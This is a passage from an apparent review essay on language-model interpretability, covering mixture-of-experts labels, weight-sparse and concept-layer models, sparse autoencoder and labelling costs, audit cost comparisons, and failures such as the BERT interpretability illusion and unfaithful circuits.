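A further test used the labels to predict behaviour on new text. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, the researchers wrote prompts in which, according to its label, the expert should become active at one word and promote another. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should respond to "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer or among the eight largest. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert unused 80 percent of the time.

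OLMoE sends each token to 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, so a random expert would be chosen 12.5 percent of the time and unused 87.5 percent of the time. This limits what these numbers show, because an expert in the top eight may only be one that the router chose. The labels clearly predict the router's choices better than chance, but they provide less evidence about what an expert does once chosen.

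### Built-in units against dictionary features

Models designed to be readable have done well in comparisons with ordinary ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. In their main model, each feed-forward block has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token. This model scored 0.866 on a detection test with 100 random neurons, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. They trained each model once.

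*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) judged about 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one weight-sparse model and about 10 percent in another to be reliably interpretable, compared with about 1 percent in a dense model.

Neither result shows whether the built-in units are easier to understand than dictionary features. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on their sparse model, but only to test whether the dictionaries would recover its neurons. On average, the transcoder feature closest to a neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the neuron's output direction, and the closest sparse autoencoder feature only 0.47. Testing which units are easier to understand would require scoring features from a dictionary trained on the ordinary model of equal quality and comparing them with the built-in neurons' score of 0.866.

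*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two approaches. Its model, MoE-X, has experts with ReLU units and a router that favours experts in which few neurons will be active. The researchers ran a detection test on 1,000 random units from each model, using a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small as the baseline.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Perplexity on web text | Detection score |
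|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 22.8 | – |
| GPT-2 Small, run through the autoencoder | 124 million, plus the autoencoder | 31.6 | Baseline |
| MoE-X Small | 180 million | 19.4 | About the same |
| MoE-X Medium | 555 million | 14.8 | Higher |

The built-in units beat the dictionary features only in a model that used more than four times as many parameters per token and predicted text much better. Yang and colleagues didn't test a dictionary on an ordinary model of the same quality, so the advantage could come from the design or from the larger model.

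They also trained models on records of chess games, where a researcher can check units against the position on the board. For each property of the board, they found the unit that detected it best, then averaged those units' F1 scores. An ordinary model with a very wide feed-forward layer scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a dictionary on a narrower model with a similar total number of parameters. But the wide layer had 8,192 neurons and the dictionary had 4,096 features, so the wide layer had more chances of a good match.

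No published study appears to have compared purpose-built units with dictionary features on the same inputs in models of equal quality. Yang and colleagues tested each unit on its own set of texts and used a language model as the judge. A direct test would show people the same sentences alongside either the active built-in units or the active dictionary features, then ask them to predict what the model would do if a researcher removed one of those units or features.

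Oskin's ordinary and set-operation models from September 2026 have almost the same perplexity, so a researcher could train a dictionary on the ordinary one and run this experiment at a small scale.

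## What does each kind of audit cost?

Whichever units turn out to be easier to understand, somebody has to pay to make them readable. The cost of an audit has three parts:

- B, the cost of building the dictionary or the specially trained model
- L, the cost of labelling and checking its parts
- r, the cost of reading one input

For n inputs, the total is B + L + n·r.

Built-in units usually have a high building cost, which is worth paying if it makes each reading cheaper and there are enough inputs to read. If method 1 has higher fixed costs and method 2 has more expensive readings, the totals are equal when

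n = [(B₁ + L₁) − (B₂ + L₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)

Suppose method 1 costs $1,000 up front and $1 per input, while method 2 costs $100 up front and $10 per input. Their total costs are equal at n = 900 / 9 = 100 inputs, so method 2 is cheaper for smaller audits and method 1 for larger ones.

B also depends on who is paying. A company already planning to train a model counts only the extra cost of making it readable. Someone auditing an existing model would have to count the whole cost of training a readable replacement, and would then have audited the replacement instead of the original.

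### Why sparse weights are expensive

Weight-sparse models take the most computation to build, 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues explain in an appendix that graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia's H100 processor does about 989 trillion operations per second with this block arithmetic, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the processor has to either multiply blocks that are mostly zeros or skip the zeros using slower arithmetic.

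Training a sparse model also wastes computation. After every step, the method keeps only the largest weights, but a weight that is zero now might be among the largest next time, so the computer has to calculate an update for every weight. A model with 400 million weights, of which 400,000 are nonzero, still needs 400 million updates. Better software could reduce this waste, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to run as efficiently as dense ones. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring between scattered weights.

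More computation wouldn't be enough either, because the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggest saving computation by explaining less of a model's behavior, for example by training a sparse model to match a dense one only on inputs that involve deception or refusals.

### The overhead of a concept layer

A layer of labelled concepts requires far fewer resources in a large model, according to Guide Labs, which makes one. The company reports that its concept layer accounts for about 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B, and it projects less than 1 percent for frontier models. The share falls because the layer grows in proportion to the width of the residual stream, while the rest of the model grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers.

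Labelling the training data also took computation. Before training, Guide Labs used a network with about 600 million parameters to label 11 billion passages. Running a network takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so labelling 1.5 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2.4 percent of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling. If computation grows in line with parameters, the concept layer and the labels together added perhaps 6 or 7 percent. This leaves out the work of making the list of concepts, but the company can reuse both the list and the labels for other models.

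The low price partly reflects how little the layer makes readable, since it covers only the last step of the computation.

### Does readability have to cost capability?

A method that takes little effort is still unattractive if it makes the model worse. *Interpretability isn't Free*, a forum post responding to Anthropic's work on the softmax linear unit, argues that a network whose units each stand for one concept should predict less well than an ordinary network of the same size. Training strongly pushes a network to make full use of every unit, so if it ends up with more concepts than units, the extra concepts must have improved its predictions. Limiting each unit to one concept would leave no room for them.

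A larger network could make up for the lost performance, but according to the post, there seems to be no natural limit to the number of useful concepts. Each finer distinction improves predictions slightly, so a larger network would also benefit from storing more concepts than it has units. The post quotes the blogger Gwern, who worried that a model might have a simple part that people can read but do its real computation elsewhere. In that case the audit would be misleading, but the model wouldn't be weaker.

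A reply to the post suggests that readability might not require a tradeoff after all. Modules with clear interfaces could make it easier for parts of a network to work together, and could help training escape poor solutions.

The weight-sparse models support the original argument. When Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser without changing their total number, circuits became simpler but predictions became worse. To get readable circuits without worse predictions, they needed a larger model.

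Other results suggest that making a model readable barely hurts its performance. Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes and two types, each with and without a concept layer. Average scores on five benchmarks were almost the same with and without the layer throughout training. They call interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale. Oskin's set-operation models also matched the perplexity of his ordinary ones at 125 million parameters.

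However, none of these models has much less superposition than an ordinary model. Steerling has ordinary lower layers and an unexplained remainder, and Oskin's models still spread some concepts over dozens of units. The post predicts lower quality only when concepts get separate units, so equal quality in these models doesn't refute that prediction.

Guide Labs' later experiments also make the "fixed tax" look less certain. Adding the concept layer made the best model size grow faster with the computing budget in models that predict the next token, and more slowly in diffusion models. The fitted curves imply that, with unlimited computation, next-token models would reach a lower loss with the layer (1.19) than without it (1.86). It is hard to see why a readability constraint would help this much. Guide Labs suggests that the curves for the concept models are too steep because a concept library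 of fixed size especially hurts the smallest models. If so, we can't learn much from the curves about how the layer would affect performance at frontier scale.

Guide Labs has no ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to compare with Steerling. Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. Those models used different data and 2 to 16 times as much computation, so we can't tell how much of the differences in scores comes from Steerling's concept layer.

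To settle the question, researchers would need to train readable and ordinary models on the same data with the same amount of computation, at several sizes and several times each, and measure how much of each model's computation people could read. The post would be wrong if the readable models remained as good as the ordinary ones with little superposition left, and right if their quality recovered only as concepts spread back over many units. A gap in quality that stayed small at every size would support the "fixed tax" hypothesis.

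### Training a dictionary

A dictionary doesn't reduce the model's capability, because the original model keeps running unchanged. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), training the dictionary also takes orders of magnitude less computation than training the original model.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A dictionary of 1 million features for one layer needs an encoder and a decoder, which together have 2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000 weights, or about 8.2 billion. That is about as many as the model has, but the dictionary needs far less training data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 500 million tokens would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Running the model to collect the activations adds at most 0.8 × 10¹⁹. The total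 is about 1/2,300 of the computation used to train Steerling. Training separate dictionaries for 32 layers would take about 1 percent.

Very large dictionaries use computation less efficiently. Templeton and colleagues note that the computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Their largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as their smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. With the same number of steps, each live feature in the largest would have taken almost three times as much computation.

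A dictionary also describes only one version of a model. Further training can change which directions the model uses, and then the auditor may have to spend B and L again. In the worst case, auditing v versions takes v × (B + L) before anyone reads an input. There is little published evidence on how long a dictionary stays accurate, so an auditor should at least measure the dictionary's reconstruction error on each new version.

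Steerling's known concepts may last longer, because further training can keep matching them to the same labels. When Guide Labs trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, the average rating of how well concepts fitted their labels barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.77 out of 5. The discovered concepts have no labels to keep them from changing, so an auditor would need to check them again after further training.

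### The price of a label

Automatic labelling has become much cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

The price of labeling a feature with a language model depends on which model is used and whether the label is tested. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports that writing one label from a feature's example texts costs about $0.0002 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.003 with GPT-4o. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent tests each label it proposes. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, measures the activations and revises the label. This takes about 13 model calls and costs $0.006 per feature,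 or up to $0.13 with a frontier model.

A revised label ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original label was compared with as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance.

Checking labels often costs more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost about $45. Some scoring methods are cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes one that compares embeddings of the label and the texts and costs about $50 for 100,000 features. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tests a scorer called Jev on the more demanding simulation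 test.

Auditing a specialised model can cost more. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that judging all 2,048 features in a dictionary for Boltz-1, a model of biological molecules, costs about $420.

The table scales these prices to 100,000 features. The studies used different language models and amounts of text, so the comparison is approximate.

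| Work | Source | Price per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| One label each, GPT-4o-mini | *Semantic Regexes* | about $20 |
| One label each, GPT-4o | *Semantic Regexes* | about $300 |
| Labels revised after tests | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | about $600 |
| Embedding score | *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | about $50 |
| Simulation score, Jev | *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* | $931 to $2,222 |
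| Simulation score, Llama 70B | *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* | about $3,600 |
| Scores for language-specific features | *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | about $8,300 |
| Judging Boltz-1 features | *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | about $20,500 |

Judging only features that reappear in several independently trained dictionaries would cut the Boltz-1 bill from $420 to about $43, not counting the cost of the extra dictionaries. But it misses some interpretable features. In a trial with 141 features, the costs imply that judging only the recurring ones found about nine interpretable features, compared with about 17 when all were judged.

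For a small audit, labelling features only when they appear may be better. Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 active features per token on average, so labelling them at $0.006 each would cost less than $2 for a typical token. Labelling the roughly 12 million live features in their largest dictionary at the same rate would cost about $72,000.

### How long a person takes

Gao and colleagues spent a working day on each circuit, including time removing unnecessary nodes and testing their descriptions by changing activations. A computer first had to search for the circuit, which took 256 pruning runs for each model and task. But the finished explanation applies to every input of that task.

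An attribution graph shows which dictionary features influenced one another, and the output, on a single prompt. Researchers have to make a new graph for each prompt because, as Gao and colleagues note, the connections between features are too noisy to read for inputs in general. In March 2025, Anthropic said that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. AI agents can now do some of this work, so that figure may be out of date.

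If a graph takes two hours per input and a circuit takes eight hours per task, the circuit saves time once an auditor has more than four inputs from the same task. If every input comes from a different task, graphs are quicker. This comparison counts only human time and leaves out training the sparse model.

### When does a costly build pay for itself?

We can compare the cost of a concept layer with that of a dictionary for an ordinary model of the same size. Steerling's main training run used about 161,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor), or $322,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. The concept layer's overhead of 6 or 7 percent comes to roughly $20,000, and labelling about 100,000 discovered concepts at $0.006 each adds $600.

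The dictionary's fixed costs are about $6,140, made up of $140 (1/2,300 of $322,000) and $6,000 for labelling a million features at $0.006 each. The concept layer's fixed costs are $20,600, which is $14,460 more. Nobody has measured how long the two kinds of reading take, but if a person's time costs $5 per input with the concept layer and $10 with the dictionary, the concept layer becomes cheaper overall after 14,460 / 5, or about 2,900, inputs.

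| Assumption | Difference in fixed costs | Saving per input | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company would train the model anyway | $14,460 | $5 | about 2,900 |
| The model exists only for the audit | $316,460 | $5 | about 63,000 |
| As in the first row, but AI does the reading | $14,460 | $0.05 | about 290,000 |

The last row shows the costs if an AI system reads each input, at an assumed 5 cents with the concept layer and 10 cents with the dictionary. Cheaper reading makes the costly build harder to justify, because the build saves less on each input. But an auditor who can read inputs for a few cents will probably read many more of them.

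Weight-sparse models need far more inputs to pay for themselves. If a dense model costs $1,000 to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost at least $100,000. Suppose each attribution graph costs $120 in human time and reading an input with a known circuit costs nothing. The sparse model would then need at least 99,000 / 120 = 825 inputs just to recover its extra training cost. If the dense model costs $1 million, the sparse one would need at least 825,000 inputs, because the extra training cost grows with the model while the saving on each input stays the same.

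### Checking costs more than reading

A quick reading can still be wrong. If an auditor checks every reading at a cost of c, the total cost becomes B + L + n·(r + c). When c is the same for both methods, it cancels out of the break-even formula, so the number of inputs needed to break even doesn't change. But the cheaper method then saves a smaller percentage on each input. If readings cost $5 and $10, it saves 50 percent. If checking adds $50 to each, the costs are $55 and $60, and it saves about 8 percent.

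Even when units are trained to match labels, someone still has to check whether the labels make sense to people. Guide Labs first asked people to name 100 of its 33,732 concepts from lists of associated words. In 55 percent of the responses, people thought the words formed a recognisable concept. Other people then rated possible names for 34 concepts, giving the company's own labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people an average of 3.50.

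The second test took 1,025 ratings, or about 30 per concept. Repeating it for the whole library would take about a million ratings. At ten seconds per rating and $60 an hour, that would cost about $170,000, several times the estimated extra cost of building the concept layer. The test would also cover only the names, not whether a concept means the same thing on a particular input.

Checking what a feature does on one input takes little computation. Ablating each of 300 active features separately means rerunning the model 300 times. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. At the speed of Steerling's training run, one processor would finish in about 40 seconds, at a cost of roughly 2 cents. Most of the effort goes into deciding what result would count against the reading and finding other inputs to test it on.

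## What can a single input not show?

A single input cannot show which rule a unit follows, such as firing when it detects a comparative, because many rules can produce the same activation on one input. This is true both of units built to be separable and of features from a dictionary.

### Many rules fit one input

A single input cannot show whether one of Oskin's double units responds to A and B together or only to A. Suppose A is 0.95 and B is 0.9, so the unit's "A and B" output is their product, 0.855. The output would be the same if B were 0.9 on every input, but the unit would then work as a plain detector of A. An input without B would distinguish these cases. If B can drop to 0.1, the output drops to 0.095, whereas if B is fixed, the output stays at 0.855. This is a realistic concern because B hardly varied in most units of Oskin's first model.

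A single input also can't show which property of the text a dictionary feature responds to. If a feature fires on "bigger" in "The cat is much bigger", it may respond to comparatives, to words about size, or to whatever follows "much". Testing it on sentences with "faster", "big" and "much milk" would help distinguish these possibilities.

A single input can't show whether an activation is constant across inputs. In the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues described, the attention head's query appeared to be constant. To check, they fixed it at a single value across all the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, but it misses a little of what the query does.

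We can work out how much a run of successes is worth. If a label is wrong on a share f of inputs, it survives n random inputs with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random inputs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

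One success rules out only labels that are wrong more than 95 percent of the time. This bound assumes that the inputs are independent random draws from the population the label is meant to cover, so a hundred tokens from the same document provide less evidence than a hundred from different documents.

If a unit fires rarely, say on one token in a thousand, a hundred random tokens will probably include none on which it fires, and a wrong label could match the unit's behavior on all of them. For such units, it is better to draw one sample from the tokens on which the unit fires and another from the tokens that fit the label, and calculate a bound for each.

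### The illusion in BERT

A label based on inputs from one population can fail on inputs from another, however many were sampled from the first. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021), which describes an attempt to interpret neurons in BERT, a language model from Google.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examines neuron 221 in the model's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs, by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash among others. In sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to historical events introduced by a date. In novels, it responded most to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set of sentences suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings were unrelated.

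To see how common this was, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' sets but only 14 percent of the random ones, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions in the activation space also produced patterns 82 percent of the time, so finding a pattern was no evidence that the neuron itself represented anything.

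Suppose, for example, that BERT represents each sentence by two numbers and places similar sentences close together, with Quora questions about songs near (5, 10) and Wikipedia sentences about dates near (5, −10). The neuron is the first number, so it is about 5 for both groups. If these are the highest values in each dataset, the neuron's top sentences will all be about songs in Quora and about dates in Wikipedia. The second number distinguishes the two groups, but someone studying only the neuron doesn't see it.

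The real datasets occupied different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could usually tell which one a sentence came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that some directions had a consistent meaning within one dataset but not in others. They recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets. "Song meanings" might be a useful description of neuron 221 for someone reading it on a question about a song, but it would fail on a passage from a novel.

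### Circuits that work for the wrong reasons

A circuit can get the right answer on every input in a test set and still misdescribe how the model gets it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the work of Gao and colleagues. Drori trained small two-layer models, some with mostly zero weights, on simple stories and searched for circuits that could do three language tasks.

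The main result largely held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, but only two of the three did on the third task. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found four problems when comparing them with the complete models.

In one of the ordinary tasks, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsensical ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95 percent accurate. It had about 30 nodes, only about three times as many as the 10 or so needed for the real task.

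The circuit's explanation leaves out how the model finds the name. In the complete model, one head attends mainly to the name to choose the pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. It can still do the task because the search kept only value channels that are nearly inactive except on names.

A node can mean one thing in the circuit and another in the complete model. One node was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the complete model. Another identified questions in the circuit, but in the complete model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. Anyone who labelled either node from the circuit would mislabel it for the model people use.

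A circuit that works on one set of inputs can fail on slightly different ones. A third task used sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The latter rule always gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender.

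The full model was right on 89 percent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used something like the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original task. Many of them failed almost completely on same-gender prompts, though each would have looked like a good explanation to someone who tested only opposite-gender prompts.

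### How a search can invent a circuit

Ablation can create behaviour that the complete model doesn't have. Suppose four nodes contribute +2, +3, −4 and −5 to the score of a nonsense answer. The total is −4, so the model rejects it. If a search switches off the last two nodes, the total becomes +5 and the remaining "circuit" produces the nonsense answer. In a model with thousands of nodes, there are a great many such combinations to search.

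Gao and colleagues had argued in an appendix that ablation was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because putting a network into an unnatural state should hurt its performance much more often than it helps. This is probably true of ablations chosen at random, but a search selects for ablations that help, and the nonsense task shows that it can find them.

Normalisation can amplify a weak signal in a pruned circuit. Before the last step, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If the right answer's signal is 2 and the whole stream has a length of 100, rescaling to a length of 1 reduces the signal to 0.02. If pruning shortens the stream to 4 but leaves the signal at 2, rescaling reduces it only to 0.5. Drori tried to prevent this by using the full model's scaling factors in the circuit, which made circuits much larger. The change helped one model's circuits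 handle same-gender prompts but made another model's circuits worse at them, so normalisation isn't the whole problem.

Drori's conclusion is limited to the search method, and the results don't show that training with sparse weights is a bad idea. Unlike the original experiments, Drori's replaced ablated activations with zero instead of their average. Drori did this because it gave smaller circuits, which surprised one commenter who had generally found the opposite. Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. The 100 searches also shared settings tuned for each model and task, so an unlucky choice of settings may have affected them all.

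Circuits from dense models have similar problems. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were right on every example but shared only 96 connections. Two circuits of those sizes picked at random from the roughly 32,500 available connections would share about 46.

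Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the same task. Drori's nonsense circuit suggests that the search may instead assemble working circuits from parts that the model normally uses differently. This fits the fact that accuracy fell to 46 percent when the researchers removed only the first circuit, even though 93 percent of the second circuit remained. Connections that are enough when they run alone may not be enough when the rest of the network is running too. Under either explanation, perfect accuracy on a set of inputs doesn't identify the mechanism.

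A circuit found for a single prompt can leave out other neurons that support the same answer. Korznikov and colleagues found a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 story prompts in their sparse model. On average, these circuits reproduced the model's probability for the right word almost exactly, and removing a typical circuit cut that probability to 12 percent of its original value. But for some prompts, the word stayed likely after the researchers removed a small circuit that could predict it alone, which suggests that other neurons also supported it.

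### Choosing ablations at random or to cause trouble

A commenter on Drori's post had seen the same problem while working on splitting models' weights into components, and proposed testing a circuit by ablating random subsets of the nodes outside it instead of all of them at once. A harder, adversarial version of the test uses optimisation to search for the subset whose ablation does the most damage.

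In the example above, the circuit consists of the nodes contributing +2 and +3. An adversary would leave the −4 and −5 nodes on, and the total would return to −4. The explanation fails because it depended on switching off nodes that mattered. If the nodes outside a circuit are irrelevant, the result shouldn't depend on which of them are on.

An adversary with too much freedom could also break a good explanation by exploiting small random effects on each input. The commenter's group therefore restricts the adversary to one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains such a weight decomposition with adversarial ablations, and argues that explanations that withstand them can be combined, which matters to anyone who hopes to add up readings of single inputs.

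Earlier work had raised doubts about ordinary ablation tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that scores for how well a circuit matches its model are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in the ablation method. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of the three failed to match it even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks, a failure that an average score or a single well-chosen example can hide.

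### Does a unit have a fixed meaning to find?

More inputs and better ablations help only if there is a stable meaning to find. In the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questions two assumptions behind much work on dictionaries. One is that a network does all its computation with directions in activation space. The other is that each direction stands for something a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that this is true of everything they compute.

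A computer program that repeats an operation may use a counter to track the repetitions. The counter has a simple job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a unit like this, the texts that activated it might have nothing obvious in common. A person could see that the unit's value was 3 on some input, but they couldn't tell what it was counting unless they understood the procedure that used it.

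Smith argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may change with context. In small language models, he found dictionary features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular kind of sentence, but their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested narrower roles. If he is right, a correct reading of a feature on one input can be wrong on another.

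Some knowledge may not correspond to any unit or direction. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible moves. If it chooses a move because a long search gave better results for that move, the reason lies in the whole search and may not be in any single part. A complete list of active features could therefore leave out the reason for the decision.

The replies to the essay concentrated on whether the hypothesis could be tested. One commenter pointed out that existing methods can't distinguish a network that doesn't compute with directions from one that computes with directions people can't understand. Smith replied that a mechanism with a clear function that didn't fit the hypothesis would be evidence against it, and cited work showing that one-dimensional features aren't enough to describe everything. Another commenter asked whether ordinary feed-forward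 blocks were already counterexamples. Smith thought that was the most straightforward way to see them, but noted that Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition suggested they might mostly manipulate directions.

A commenter offered a partial defence, arguing that directions are a natural choice when a network has to combine several properties and make decisions based on them. Smith agreed there were theoretical reasons to expect directions, but thought the best evidence was that researchers keep finding directions that reliably change a model's behaviour.

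In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asked, how does the feature understand the concept? He still considered dictionaries useful for exploring a model. That seems sensible for an auditor too, because finding a feature for deception on one input is informative even if the hypothesis is false. Failing to find one is much less informative, since the model might behave deceptively without any single feature for deception.

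### Explaining one weight on every input

Another approach is to look for parts small enough that one description covers all their uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this with single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. Without choosing a task first, they set a weight to zero, recorded where in a large sample of text this changed the transformer's predictions most, and gave those passages to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each testing for a condition under which the weight might matter, such as "the current token is a digit".

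To score a function, the researchers removed the weight, restored it only where the function applied, and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed. They then repeated the measurement with the weight restored only where the function did not apply. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the function applies reduces the increase to 0.0002, a recovery of 80 percent. Restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0009, a recovery of 10 percent. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, so this function scores 0.80, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function that applied to more than half of all tokens failed automatically, because otherwise one that applied to every token would get a perfect score.

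The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose description passed. The strictest test used ten new text samples and required a weight's average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
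| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML abstract, under the earlier title *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The dense models lost most of their apparent success under the strictest test, so checking against one new sample had been too easy. The sparse models lost more than 40 percent of theirs but still scored well above the dense ones. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the order of the four models.

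On a single input, a person reading a unit's activation sees only the total of its weighted inputs, which can hide structure that the individual weights reveal. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to detect numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights included separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responded to verbs of speech such as "whispered", while some of its weights lowered its activation on verbs such as "thought" and "believed".

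One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. When descriptions of this weight could refer only to the current token, the best score was −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing them to also refer to the previous eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a clear role that a short function of nearby tokens can't express.

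Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it does. They tested weights on new text of the same kind the models had trained on, so the descriptions might fail on other kinds of text, as the descriptions of BERT's neurons did.

### Turning a reading into evidence

The bound on the failure rate applies to inputs drawn at random, but a well-chosen input can be far more informative than a random one. If two rules agree on the first input and disagree on the second, the second can rule out one of them. For the unit with A = 0.95 and B = 0.9, that second input is one with A but without B.

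But a contrast between two inputs reveals only what differs between them. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them never changes the name. These swaps therefore don't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name to where the model uses it. Replacing activations with their averages over all the training text does reveal that part, because it removes the name as well.

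Ablating a unit tests whether it mattered on this input, although a negligible effect may only mean that other units do the same job. A stricter test checks the meaning someone has assigned to the unit. If they claim that only the sign of a quotation-mark detector's activation matters, replacing an activation of 3 with another positive value the unit often takes, such as 1.5, shouldn't change the output. Gao and colleagues' circuits passed such tests on some tasks but not all.

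The most convincing check is to predict something nobody has yet observed. Gao and colleagues predicted from their bracket circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the complete model's errors on those lists closely followed the strength of the channel that carries the average signal for opening brackets.

The same explanation predicts the opposite mistake. Suppose the model writes two closing brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. A list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model closes it correctly. Adding a four-token code comment before the list, with two unmatched opening brackets, raises the average to 3/14, or about 0.21. The explanation predicts that the model will now write two closing brackets instead of one, and the researchers were able to fool it with such a comment. A general weakness with long lists would explain the first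 error but not this one.

The same check would have shown that Drori's circuits were misleading. If the model chose the opposite gender to the second name, as those circuits do, it would fail whenever both people have the same gender, but it got 81 percent of those sentences right.
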